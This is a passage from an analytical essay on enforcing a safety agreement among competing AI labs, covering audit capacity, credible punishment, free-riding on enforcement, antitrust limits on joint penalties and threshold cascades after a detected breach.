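Whether a larger group runs short of capacity depends on how the capacity C changes with the number of members n. A signal about the whole group, such as a market price or a fishery's total catch, has a roughly fixed capacity, so each new member reduces the share per member. eBay and Airbnb rate each seller or host separately, so capacity grows with membership. Rivals also add to C if they are independent, but not if they share a source.

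### Random audits come close to the limit

Inspectors who can't fully watch every lab could gather a little information about each one, or examine a few thoroughly and ignore the rest that quarter. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, in a large group, thoroughly examining a few at random works almost as well as the best possible method.

In this version, an audit publicly reveals exactly what a player did, and every player has the same independent chance of being audited each period. If auditors cover an average of k of n labs each period, that chance is k/n. An audit that shows only whether a lab complied provides at most one bit of information, so the capacity per lab is at most k/n bits per period.

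Cooperation is possible under random audits when

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,n\ln n}{C}$$

is small enough, and impossible under any kind of monitoring when (1 − δ)n/C is large enough. The two conditions differ by a factor of ln n, which is 1.1 for three labs, 2.5 for twelve and 6.9 for a thousand. However, neither condition specifies how small or large is enough, so they can't tell an inspectorate how many auditors to hire.

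The extra factor comes from bad luck. The strategy in the proof divides time into long blocks and keeps a separate account for each player, based only on the evidence about that player. At the end of a block, these accounts determine how well each player does in the next one. An extreme run of luck can exhaust one player's account, and then cooperation breaks down for everyone until the block ends. With more players, such a run is more likely to affect at least one of them, but slightly more patience compensates by allowing longer blocks, in which extreme runs are much rarer.

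### When everyone pays for one lab's breach

Random audits work in this theory because penalties can fall on individual players. Sugaya and Wolitzky also study collective incentives, where the players' future payoffs all move together, as when a price war ends a cartel. Their term, "co-linear equilibria", also covers cases where some players always gain when others lose. Under collective incentives, cooperation requires patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), to grow roughly exponentially with the number of players, even if everyone can see exactly what everyone else did.

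With collective punishment, the best rule is to punish every lab when the number of breaches reaches some threshold. If the threshold is low, accidental breaches can destroy the agreement. A high threshold avoids this, but it also makes Lab A's cheating very unlikely to be the breach that triggers punishment.

The running example shows how quickly the problem grows. Each lab earns 10 a quarter while the agreement lasts, 14 in a quarter when it cheats, and 6 once the agreement has ended. Honest labs again have a 10% chance of an accidental breach. Under the collective rule, the labs see every breach and abandon the agreement for good once enough occur in the same quarter. With these payoffs, Lab A complies if

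$$D-F \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

where F is the chance that accidents alone end the agreement in a quarter, and D is how much Lab A's cheating adds to that chance. For twelve labs the best threshold is three breaches, which makes F 11.1% and D 19.2%. The difference of 8.1 points is enough only if δ is at least 0.925.

For comparison, suppose auditors examine two randomly chosen labs each quarter and never make a mistake. A lab found in breach, even an accidental one, permanently loses its place and earns 6 from then on, while the others continue with a replacement. The table gives the patience needed under each system as 1/(1 − δ). If δ reflects only the chance that the agreement lapses, this is the number of quarters the labs expect the agreement to last.

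| Parties | Breaches that end the agreement | Patience needed: collective punishment, all labs visible | Patience needed: individual punishment, two audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 quarters | 2.9 quarters |
| 6 | 2 | 6.5 quarters | 4.8 quarters |
| 12 | 3 | 13 quarters | 8.5 quarters |
| 24 | 5 | 45 quarters | 16 quarters |
| 48 | 10 | 276 quarters | 31 quarters |

When δ is 0.8, which gives labs a patience of five quarters, two audits with individual penalties can hold six labs to the agreement. Collective punishment cannot, even with complete information. With three labs, the two systems are almost equally demanding. The difference becomes very large only when there are many more labs than today's frontier labs.

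Sugaya and Wolitzky trace the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow because each would see that failing to do his part meant "the abandoning of the whole project". He thought a thousand people could not. Their modern example of a large group that does cooperate is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales, and those who break its rules may face searches, fines, the seizure of their syrup and eventually the loss of their farms. AI labs can't currently impose legally backed penalties like these on individual rivals.

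### Earlier results on large groups

Game theorists already knew that noise could defeat cooperation in large groups. Edward Green in 1980, Hamid Sabourian in 1990, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky in 2001 proved versions of this for groups that grow without limit while the players' patience stays fixed. Their theorems describe what eventually happens as a group grows, but don't specify how large it must be before cooperation fails.

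*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) made the effect measurable. (A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is good enough for all of them, including cooperation.) The paper uses differential privacy, a standard from computer science that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. If one player's conduct can barely affect the signals that others see, those signals keep its conduct private and so protect it from punishment.

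Their bound is easy to apply to inspections. When inspectors see the conduct of k randomly chosen labs out of n, the temptation that any lab can resist in a given period is at most

$$\bar u\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

If Lab A's quarterly payoffs range from 6 to 14, δ is 0.8 and inspectors see two labs, the bound from Pai and colleagues is 64/n. With a gain of 4, no group of more than sixteen labs can comply. Under the earlier inspection formula, compliance already fails at eight labs, because that formula uses the actual loss of 16, while the bound uses the largest possible loss, a fall from 14 to 6 in every future quarter.

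They also apply their method to an oligopoly in which firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which shifts with random changes in demand. As the number of firms grows, each firm's output has less effect on the price, and eventually collusion becomes impossible.

Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that earlier methods would rule out cooperation only when (1 − δ)²n is large relative to the available information, whereas their theorem requires only that (1 − δ)n be large. With δ at 0.99, and ignoring constants, this lowers the threshold from 10,000 players per unit of information to 100. They get the stronger result by considering incentives across the whole game, because an agreement can make one quarter's evidence decisive for everything that follows but can't do this in every quarter.

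### What the theory implies for three to twelve labs

The main formula rules out almost nothing for groups this small. With a single alarm, δ at 0.8 and noise of 10%, ε exceeds the whole range of payoffs until the group has about 355 members. With noise of 1%, the group must reach about 53,000 members before ε falls within that range. The theorem describes how requirements grow in large groups, and its constants are too loose to settle small cases, so these figures don't mean that 300 labs could cooperate with one alarm. The older bound from Pai and colleagues is more informative at this scale, and direct calculations like those in the tables are better still.

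The inequality in the companion paper applies to groups of any size, and it shows a loss that p alone doesn't measure. Suppose a lab earns 10 a quarter inside the agreement and 6 outside it, δ is 0.8, and a test wrongly accuses honest labs 10% of the time. If the test catches 70% of cheats, any arrangement that deters cheating must leave an honest lab outside the agreement at least 6% of the time, with earlier quarters weighted more heavily. If it catches only 40%, the minimum rises to 25%. Weak evidence therefore makes an agreement less valuable to honest labs, which reduces what a cheat has to lose.

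The number of parties can also be a misleading measure of how much information an agreement needs. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market with one seller who is tempted to cut quality and many buyers who are not tempted to cheat. Monitoring the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. Similarly, in the earlier example of two leaders and four followers, two inspection teams could deter all six labs by focusing on the leaders.

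The assumption that accidents are independent is also doubtful for AI labs, which use similar methods and often the same suppliers and evaluators. Their accidents are linked if, for example, one faulty testing tool causes breaches at several labs in the same quarter. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend their theorem to separate clusters of players with linked accidents, but the bound weakens as the clusters grow. If all the labs belong to one cluster, the bound no longer depends on n. Linked accidents could still help investigators, because a breach at every lab at once suggests a common fault, while a breach at Lab A alone looks more deliberate.

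Finally, the main theorem assumes that every player responds to incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that if some members of a large population never contribute to a shared good, voluntary contributions become impossible, even when rewards can go to particular individuals. That result is also about large populations, but the chance of having such a member rises quickly in small groups too. If each lab has an independent 5% chance of being one that would never comply, the chance of at least one is 14% with three labs, 26% with six and 46% with twelve. Better detection would identify such a lab but would not change its behaviour.

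## Punishing the lab that is caught

Catching Lab A deters nobody unless a penalty follows. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point about arms control in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" The debate over a nuclear test ban was then mostly about how to detect secret tests. Iklé argued that a state would still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001) reassessed the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

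Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already considered four reactions to a detected violation: a turn in world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would be without an agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He summed up the cheat's view of restoration as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since the cheat gains if it goes unnoticed and otherwise ends up where it would have been anyway.

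In the running example, the labs can only threaten to go back to racing, which is restoration in Iklé's sense. This threat still deters Lab A if it values the agreement enough, since its quarterly payoff would drop from 10 to 6. But a lab that expects to do well in a race would lose little. If Lab A would earn 9 a quarter while racing and δ is 0.8, it would lose 4 by getting caught, no more than it gains from one quarter of cheating.

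Iklé thought that penalties beyond restoration would deter more, but they require what he called a "double sacrifice". The punishers must spend more on their own defence and accept the risk of a faster arms race.

### Who is at fault, who gets hurt and who cares

In 1985 the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that retaliation can support cooperation only if the players can identify the defector, can focus their retaliation on it, and have enough reason to punish it.

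All three are easier to meet in a small group. When only two labs have an agreement, the injured lab knows who cheated, and its retaliation hurts only the cheater. In a group of six, the injured lab has five suspects, and if it responds by resuming the forbidden work, it also hurts the four labs that did nothing wrong.

A larger group is also more likely to include members who don't much mind the breach. Roberts saw this happen as arms control moved from treaties between Washington and Moscow to treaties with many parties. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Enforcement came to depend on a few states that cared, above all the United States, whose own interest came and went. Roberts also suspected that some governments disputed Washington's evidence because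 that was more convenient than joining in penalties.

He did see an advantage in having many members. The worldwide treaties helped governments build coalitions, and he thought the treaties were essential to the harsh terms imposed on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. A pact with twelve labs would similarly offer more potential allies, if one lab were willing to lead.

### How fast the required detection rate rises

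More labs can also mean that each has less to lose if caught. The extreme case is a winner-take-all market. Suppose n labs compete for a prize worth 1 unit a quarter. While they all comply, each gets an equal share, 1/n. A lab that cheats takes the whole prize until somebody catches it, after which cooperation ends and no lab earns anything.

In the notation of the earlier deterrence condition, Lab A earns 1/n by complying, 1 by cheating and 0 after a collapse. Cheating therefore gains it 1 − 1/n a quarter, and getting caught costs it its share in every future quarter. It complies if

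$$p\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Multiplying both sides by n and rearranging gives

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{(n-1)(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

The required detection rate therefore rises in proportion to the number of rivals. The table uses a quarterly δ of 0.95 and lists the required rates next to the detection rates calculated earlier for inspectors, rivals and leaks combined.

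| Parties | Gain from a quarter of cheating | Loss if caught | Detection needed | Detection with independent rivals | Detection with one shared source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 6.3 | 11% | 43% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 3.2 | 26% | 39% | 25% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 1.6 | 58% | 50% | 17% |

With independent rivals, deterrence holds at three and six labs but fails at twelve, even though a lab that cheats is more likely to be caught in the largest group. With a shared source, deterrence already fails narrowly at six. Most of the change comes from the loss, which shrinks by three-quarters between three labs and twelve, while the gain from cheating grows by about a third.

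The less patient the labs are, the fewer of them can sustain cooperation. Even when detection is certain, the limit is 20 labs at a discount factor δ of 0.95, ten at 0.9 and five at 0.8.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for AI as it is now, since several labs sell similar models side by side and a secret lead wouldn't take every customer from all of them. Let f be the fraction of each rival's share that a cheat captures, and v the fraction of its own share that each lab keeps after the agreement collapses. The requirement becomes

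$$p\;\ge\;\frac{f}{1-v}\cdot\frac{(n-1)(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

If a lab that cheats captures a quarter of its rivals' business and a collapse still leaves everyone with nothing, the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls to 3%, 7% and 14% for three, six and twelve labs. Every detection rate in the table meets these thresholds. If the labs would keep half of their shares after a collapse, the thresholds roughly double to 5%, 13% and 29%, and the detection rate for twelve labs with a shared source is again too low.

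The number of labs doesn't affect the required detection rate if newcomers don't reduce what the others earn from the agreement. In the running example, if the payoffs stay at 10, 14 and 6 and δ is 0.95, the required rate is about 5% for any number of labs. Constant payoffs are a suitable assumption for benefits that all labs enjoy in full, such as a lower risk of catastrophe. Profits that the labs have to divide are more like the prize.

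A fine on Lab A alone could make up the shortfall in the winner-take-all case. With twelve labs and independent rivals, the fine would have to be about 0.23 units, or roughly three weeks of the whole industry's prize. With a shared source, it would have to be 3.7 units, or most of a year of that prize.

### Leaving the penalty to somebody else

So far the penalty has followed automatically. In practice somebody has to impose it, and each rival may hope that another will.

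The World Trade Organization (WTO) has this problem because it has no prosecutor, so a member that thinks another has broken the rules must bring the case itself. Johns and Pelc (2017), in *Free-Riding on Enforcement in the WTO*, compare two of Canada's complaints against the United States. In 1998 the US blocked Canadian trucks carrying cattle and pigs, and Canada filed a dispute after 15 days. A 1996 US law subsidized corn exports, which lowered prices for corn growers around the world. Canada challenged it after 4,025 days, more than eleven years, and no other member had done so in the meantime.

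The truck ban harmed only Canada, so Canada would get the whole benefit of a successful case, but ending the subsidies would benefit every corn producer. WTO rules also oblige a losing government to extend its concessions to all members. The complainant still pays the legal fees alone, which average a few million dollars, and it alone suffers the damage to diplomatic relations, which may matter more. Officials told Johns and Pelc that Japan's foreign ministry regularly stops the trade ministry from filing complaints against China.

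They formalize this with a game in which n countries suffer from the same policy. In each period, every country privately learns how strong the domestic pressure to challenge the policy is, then decides whether to file a case or wait. One complaint settles the matter for everyone. If the same total harm is spread over more countries, each becomes less likely to file. The larger number of possible complainants can make up for this when litigation is cheap, but when it is expensive, the chance that anyone files falls.

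This differs from the volunteer's dilemma over reporting, where the benefit to each witness stayed the same however many there were. Suppose Lab A's rivals lose 12 units in total from its breach, split equally, and a rival that punishes it loses another 3. With three labs, each of the two rivals has lost 6 and has good reason to act. With six, each has lost 2.4, so no rival will punish Lab A alone. With twelve, each has lost about 1.1. Lab A would therefore do better to take a few customers from every rival than to ruin one. If its secret research endangers everybody, however, the harm to each rival doesn't shrink as the number of labs grows, and free-riding is a smaller problem.

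Johns and Pelc tested their argument on 360 WTO disputes from 1995 to 2013. As they expected, governments took longer to challenge policies that harmed many countries. Complainants were also more likely to win those cases, because a government that could wait for others to file would bring only a strong case. The data can't show how many violations went unchallenged. A blocked border is also easier to notice than a subsidy's effect on prices, so the two Canadian cases may exaggerate the difference. But if labs behave the same way, they will wait for nearly conclusive proof before punishing anyone, and Lab A will gain 4 units for every quarter they wait.

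Sharing the cost would help, since five rivals splitting a cost of 3 would pay 0.6 each to prevent a loss of 2.4. But governments seldom manage to share it. More than 90% of the disputes affected several countries, yet fewer than 10% had more than one complainant. When the European Community and the United States tried to challenge Japan's liquor laws together, they disagreed over the legal criteria. Companies have sometimes coordinated governments instead. Alcohol lobbies in Canada, Europe and the US brought their governments together against Korean tariffs, and Nike pressed both the EU and the US to challenge Argentina's restrictions on footwear. A large customer or investor with ties to several labs could similarly coordinate their response to a breach.

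### When the others would rather forgive

Rivals that overcome free-riding may still not want to carry out the threat if the penalty is to end the agreement, because that hurts them too. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains in a discussion of agreements between countries that once somebody has cheated, all the players would gain by renegotiating and cooperating again. Since everyone can foresee this, nobody should believe the threat to stop cooperating for good.

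Barrett (1998) used this idea in *A Theory of International Cooperation* to work out how large an agreement can be. In his model, a threat must be credible for the punishers as a group, meaning that they couldn't all do better by overlooking the breach or agreeing on a milder response. The more parties there are, the more the others lose by punishing severely enough to deter one cheat.

A simple version of his model shows where the limit comes from. Each lab that complies pays a cost a and provides a benefit g to every lab, including itself, where a is larger than g. If everyone races, they all get zero. Suppose Lab A cheats. The other n − 1 labs can end the agreement and get zero, or carry on without Lab A and get g(n − 1) − a each. They will end it only if carrying on is no better:

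$$g(n-1)-a\le 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\le 1+\frac{a}{g}$$

With six labs, the payoffs of 10, 14 and 6 mean that each lab earns 6 if all of them race, loses 5.6 if it holds back, and gains 1.6 for every lab that holds back, including itself. The limit on group size is then 4.5, so no group of more than four labs can credibly threaten to race.

| Parties | Each earns if all comply | Each other lab earns by carrying on without Lab A | Each earns by racing | Would the others end the agreement? |
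|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 6 | No |
| 6 | 10 | 8.4 | 6 | No |
| 12 | 19.6 | 18 | 6 | No |

In the group of six, the other five are better off restraining themselves without Lab A than racing against it. If Lab A knows this, it no longer faces the loss of 16 that was supposed to deter it. It can cheat openly and earn 14 a quarter for as long as the others keep restraining themselves.

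The threat is credible with four labs, but the agreement is worth little. Each lab earns only 0.8 more than it would by racing, so with δ at 0.8 Lab A loses 3.2 if caught, less than its gain of 4. With δ at 0.95 the loss rises to 15.2, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 26% to deter it. Barrett finds the same trade-off in general, with large groups able to sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

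Barrett's limit on the number of parties depends on costs and benefits, so it isn't a fixed number. According to the published version of *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999), three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 can be a small number for others.

Barrett's model assumes that nobody can be excluded from the benefits of cooperation, as with protection of the ozone layer. It applies less well if the labs can withhold something valuable from the cheat alone, because Lab A's rivals can then punish it without destroying their agreement. The Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country has joined, restricts trade between parties and outsiders. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable way to deter free-riding.

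The agreement could also let only some labs punish a breach. Suppose Lab A breaches in the group of six, and three rivals may then race for a few quarters while Lab A and the other two comply. The three racers earn 10.8 each, more than the 10 they would get by forgiving Lab A, so they have no incentive to stop early. Lab A earns 5.2. However, Lab A must keep complying while it is punished, two innocent labs lose as much as it does, and the punishment consists of the dangerous work that the agreement was meant to prevent.

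Large groups have better prospects of cooperating when players follow fixed habits and never renegotiate. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, modelled populations in which individuals repeatedly play a public-goods game and copy successful strategies. In each round, contributors give something up, and everyone in the game shares the resulting benefit equally. Larger games made cooperation harder to evolve, but some strategies could always stabilize it if the population was large enough. Remembering more past rounds made cooperation easier to evolve when games were small. A handful of labs whose executives can talk to each other is very different from the large populations of imitators in this evolutionary biology model.

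### Experiments with penalties that hit one player

Laboratory experiments suggest that being able to target a penalty can matter more than the number of players. In an ordinary oligopoly, firms punish a cheater by increasing production, which lowers the price for all of them. In a 2015 experiment, Catherine Roux and Christian Thöni compared such markets with ones where participants could also punish a particular competitor. Targeted punishment increased collusion, and the effect was stronger in markets with more firms. This fits Sugaya and Wolitzky's comparison of collective and individual punishment.

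People also punish more than simple self-interest would predict. In 2007, Jeffrey Carpenter studied groups whose members could contribute to a shared good and pay to punish those who held back. Large groups contributed at rates no lower than small ones, because the amount of punishment didn't fall much with size. Contributions fell when Carpenter made it harder for members to monitor one another. The threat of punishment may therefore deter labs less, since Lab A's rivals can see very little of what it does.

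The results are encouraging for larger groups, but the participants had an easier task than labs would. They could punish by pressing a button, and they knew the price in advance. A lab that punishes Lab A may be sued, and it has to justify the expense to its shareholders.

### Penalties that labs, suppliers and governments could use

The other labs could start by excluding Lab A from whatever they share. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists things labs might do together, such as testing each other's models, reporting incidents, exchanging safety methods and pooling computing power. An excluded lab loses more when the group is larger. If each other lab's contribution is worth 0.3 units a quarter to Lab A and δ is 0.8, Lab A loses 6 units from permanent exclusion with five partners and about 13 with eleven. But all the partners have to join in, and cutting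 a reckless lab off from safety research could make it more dangerous.

If labs paid a deposit, nobody would have to volunteer to punish a lab that is caught. Each lab could place money with a trustee when it joins and forfeit it if independent auditors confirm a breach. The labs would have to pay before anyone cheats, when they have the least reason to refuse. The deposit would have to be very large to deter a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

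Suppliers could do more damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains that its draft treaty, which would pool states' intelligence about violations, also relies heavily on the narrow supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines TSMC needs. A refusal by any one of these companies could stop a lab from expanding, and the number of firms that must agree to refuse doesn't grow with the number of labs.

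Suppliers may be more willing to cut off a lab that is caught when there are more labs. If all labs buy equal quantities of chips, refusing to sell to one puts a third of those sales at risk when there are three labs, but only a twelfth when there are twelve. When chips are scarce, the other labs will buy whatever the punished lab can't. But that lab keeps the chips it already has, which may be enough for a good deal of research, and a lab that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia. Some suppliers of computing power, such as Google, also compete with their customers and could use an alleged breach as an excuse to weaken them.

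Governments can punish a lab without waiting for other labs to agree. MIRI's proposal mainly targets states that break the rules or refuse to join. It would deny them chips and ban imports of their AI services, and could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A government could punish a single company with more ordinary tools, including fines, the loss of public contracts and limits on its computing power. These penalties don't have to weaken as the number of labs grows, although several violations at once could overwhelm the agency responsible. A government might also be more reluctant to shut down one of only two domestic frontier labs than one of twelve, for fear of helping foreign rivals.

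Existing penalties, such as SB 53's fines of up to $1 million, are small compared with these possibilities. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and a lab that believes it is a few months from a permanent lead may be adventurous.

### How antitrust law limits joint action

Labs in the United States can't simply agree to impose these penalties together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

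The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction of output. If a court decides that restricting output is its only purpose, the agreement is illegal in itself, and even a compelling safety argument is unlikely to change that. The risk depends on the agreement's wording and structure, and is greater for companies that promise to slow down collectively than for companies that fund safety research together and set their own timetables.

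Competing labs that jointly refuse to deal with a cheat may also be running an illegal boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and had set up their own tribunals to decide who had broken the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against them, despite their argument that they were only protecting themselves from copying. A group of AI labs that investigated Lab A, found it guilty and told chipmakers to stop supplying it would look uncomfortably similar.

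Each lab may still decide for itself to stop sharing research with Lab A or to criticize it in public. But penalties that labs decide on separately are the most exposed to free-riding, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. Three labs might punish Lab A without an explicit agreement because each has enough at stake to act alone, whereas twelve would need to coordinate, which the law makes risky.

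The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research partnerships some protection from antitrust liability. Courts judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a joint pause. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions tied to specific safety triggers, with time limits and regular review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets competitors exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, could serve as another model. A similar rule for AI would do more to help labs share evidence of a breach than to help them punish it.

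Regulators could also clarify the law without waiting for Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Commission, dissented, and Felstead thinks there may therefore be some interest in new guidelines. Ferguson does, however, distrust the labs' requests for an exemption. The labs could meanwhile ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a particular proposal, including the proposed penalties.

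Antitrust law might make the threat to resume racing after a breach more credible. If labs can't legally meet to agree on a penalty, they may also be unable to meet to call one off. Lab A's rivals might then each decide to go back to racing, even though all of them would prefer to forgive the breach. Barrett applies his limit only to states, partly because firms whose cooperation is illegal may be unable to negotiate openly.

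## How one detected defection changes the other labs' decisions

Once Lab A's breach becomes known, every other lab has to decide whether to keep complying, whatever happens to Lab A. If enough of them stop, the agreement ends even though nobody chose to end it.

### What the other labs learn from a breach

Take Lab B, which has complied throughout. It can draw several conclusions from the news about Lab A, and they point in different directions.

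| What Lab B may conclude | Effect on its decision |
|---|---|
| Monitoring works | Favours staying, since Lab B would probably get caught too |
| Lab A is unreliable | Favours staying if the others can penalize or restrain Lab A, and leaving if they can't |
| Other labs may be cheating unseen | Favours leaving |
| Other labs may now leave | Favours leaving, even if Lab B believes they have all complied so far |

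When Lab A is caught cheating, Lab B should judge the monitoring partly by how long the cheating lasted. Suppose Lab B had thought it equally likely that monitoring catches 40% or 10% of continuing defections each quarter. Its average estimate was 25%, right at the threshold for deterrence in the running example. If Lab A was caught in its first quarter of cheating, the 40% rate becomes four times as likely as the 10% rate, and Lab B's estimate rises to 34%. If Lab A was caught in the ninth quarter, after eight undetected ones, the estimate falls to 14%.

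Lab B may also have been unsure how common cheating is. Say it thought each rival had either a 5% or a 35% chance of cheating, with both figures equally likely, for an average of 20%. The news about Lab A alone raises its estimate for each of the others to 31%. (The rise should be smaller if Lab A had an unusual motive, such as looming bankruptcy.)

Lab B's trust in its other four rivals also depends on how reliably the monitors detect cheating. If the monitors inspect all four and find nothing, but catch only a quarter of cheats, Lab B should still think that each has a 25% chance of cheating. If they catch 80%, that chance drops to 7%. A thorough round of inspections that finds no other cheating straight after a breach could therefore leave Lab B trusting its remaining rivals more than it did before.

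Inspections do less to reduce the fear that other labs will leave the agreement, because that fear can be self-fulfilling. Lab B may be sure that Labs C and D are honest, yet leave because it expects them to panic and leave. If they did, Lab B would do worse by staying. With the payoffs from the earlier discussion of forgiveness, a lab that complies for a quarter while the other five race earns 2, compared with 6 if it races too.

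### How one exit can lead to the next

A lab's compliance threshold is the number of known defectors at which it stops complying. The idea comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, which defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Its main example was riots.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others they must see rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows.

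For labs, count Lab A as the initial defector and let D be the number of labs that have stopped complying. The next count is

$$D_{\text{next}} = 1 + \text{the number of other labs with thresholds of } D \text{ or less}$$

The cascade stops when the count no longer changes.

| Thresholds of the other five labs | Average threshold | Labs out of compliance, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
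| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.6 | 1, 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 1 |

Raising the lowest threshold from 1 to 2 saves the whole agreement. The average threshold is a poor guide to whether an agreement will hold, since five labs that would each leave at the second defection stay in the agreement after Lab A's breach, while a group with a higher average collapses. Reassurance is therefore most useful when it goes to the lab most likely to leave next, and reassuring the most committed lab would not change the outcome.

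Granovetter warned against inferring people's motives from what the group does. In his example of two almost identical crowds, newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. If an agreement between AI labs collapsed, commentators might similarly conclude that all the labs had secretly wanted to race.

An agreement saved by a gap in the thresholds is still fragile. If each of the five labs in the second row also has a 5% chance per quarter of leaving for reasons of its own, any such exit raises the count to two and causes the remaining labs to leave. If Lab A stays in breach throughout, the chance of this happening is 23% in one quarter and 64% over a year. Once Lab A returns to compliance, a single exit no longer reaches the other labs' thresholds. In Granovetter's simplest model, by contrast, people who join the riot never leave it, so the count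 cannot fall.

Random behaviour of this kind also makes the exact thresholds less important. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so easier to predict. That predictability doesn't necessarily help a pact, since chance exits can keep a cascade going past a gap in the thresholds that would otherwise have stopped it.

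### Whether larger groups are easier to break

A larger group is more likely to contain a lab that leaves the agreement at the first breach. If each lab other than the defector has an independent 15% chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves is 28% with three labs, 56% with six and 83% with twelve.

But each lab's 15% chance of leaving may not stay constant as the number of labs grows. One defector removes half of the restraint that each honest lab was relying on from others when there are three labs, but only one-eleventh when there are twelve. The last column below shows the results if each lab's chance of leaving halves whenever the number of labs doubles.

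| Parties | At least one leaves if each has a 15% chance | Each lab's chance if it shrinks with group size | At least one leaves in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 30% | 51% |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 56% |
| 12 | 83% | 7.5% | 58% |

The effect of group size almost disappears. Losing one lab is also less serious when eleven others remain in the agreement than when two do, provided that its exit doesn't lead others to leave.

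The payoffs used earlier for the threat to race show how thresholds could rise with group size. A lab that holds back with three others earns 6.8 per quarter, more than the 6 it would earn in an open race. With only two others, it earns 5.2. If six labs compare only these figures, they tolerate two defectors and stop holding back when a third defects. In a group of twelve, they would tolerate eight, because the four labs still holding back would each earn more than in a race. If each lab's restraint is worth only half as much to the others in the larger group, they would tolerate at most five. Granovetter allowed thresholds to be either absolute numbers or proportions of the group.

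Having more labs does not help if a single defector can win outright. A lab that expects Lab A to gain a permanent lead from one year of secret work has little reason to care that ten others are still complying. One detected defection is enough to make it defect too, whatever the size of the group. Larger groups are therefore safest when the harm from cheating accumulates gradually and least safe when one breach decides the race.

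### When only some labs see the evidence

In the threshold model, every lab knows how many others have defected. Economists have also studied games in which each player sees only its own dealings.

In models by Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma and can't recognize each other. Kandori and Ellison examined a strategy called contagion, in which a player who meets a defection defects against all future opponents (Deb and González-Díaz 2019). Some of those opponents then do the same, so news of the defection spreads through players' behaviour without anyone announcing it. Players cooperate because a single defection would eventually lead others to defect against them.

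If labs pair up at random each quarter to check each other's work and Lab A cheats its partner, the number of labs that have stopped cooperating can at most double every quarter. Cooperation therefore takes at least three quarters to collapse completely among six labs, and at least four among twelve. Doubling the number of labs delays Lab A's punishment by only about a quarter, though the spread slows when labs that have already stopped cooperating are paired with each other.

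A lab that Lab A cheated may prefer to absorb the loss and keep cooperating, because retaliating against its next partner would speed up a collapse that will hurt it too. But if cheated labs keep cooperating, the threat of contagion disappears. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solves this by moderating the punishment, so that sufficiently patient players have reason both to avoid starting the contagion and to join in once it has started. According to the paper, such cooperation can survive small amounts of noise.

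AI labs know whom they are dealing with, but they may see different evidence. Lab B might learn privately that Lab A has cheated and respond by quietly resuming the forbidden work. Lab C, which never saw Lab A's breach, would see only Lab B cheating.

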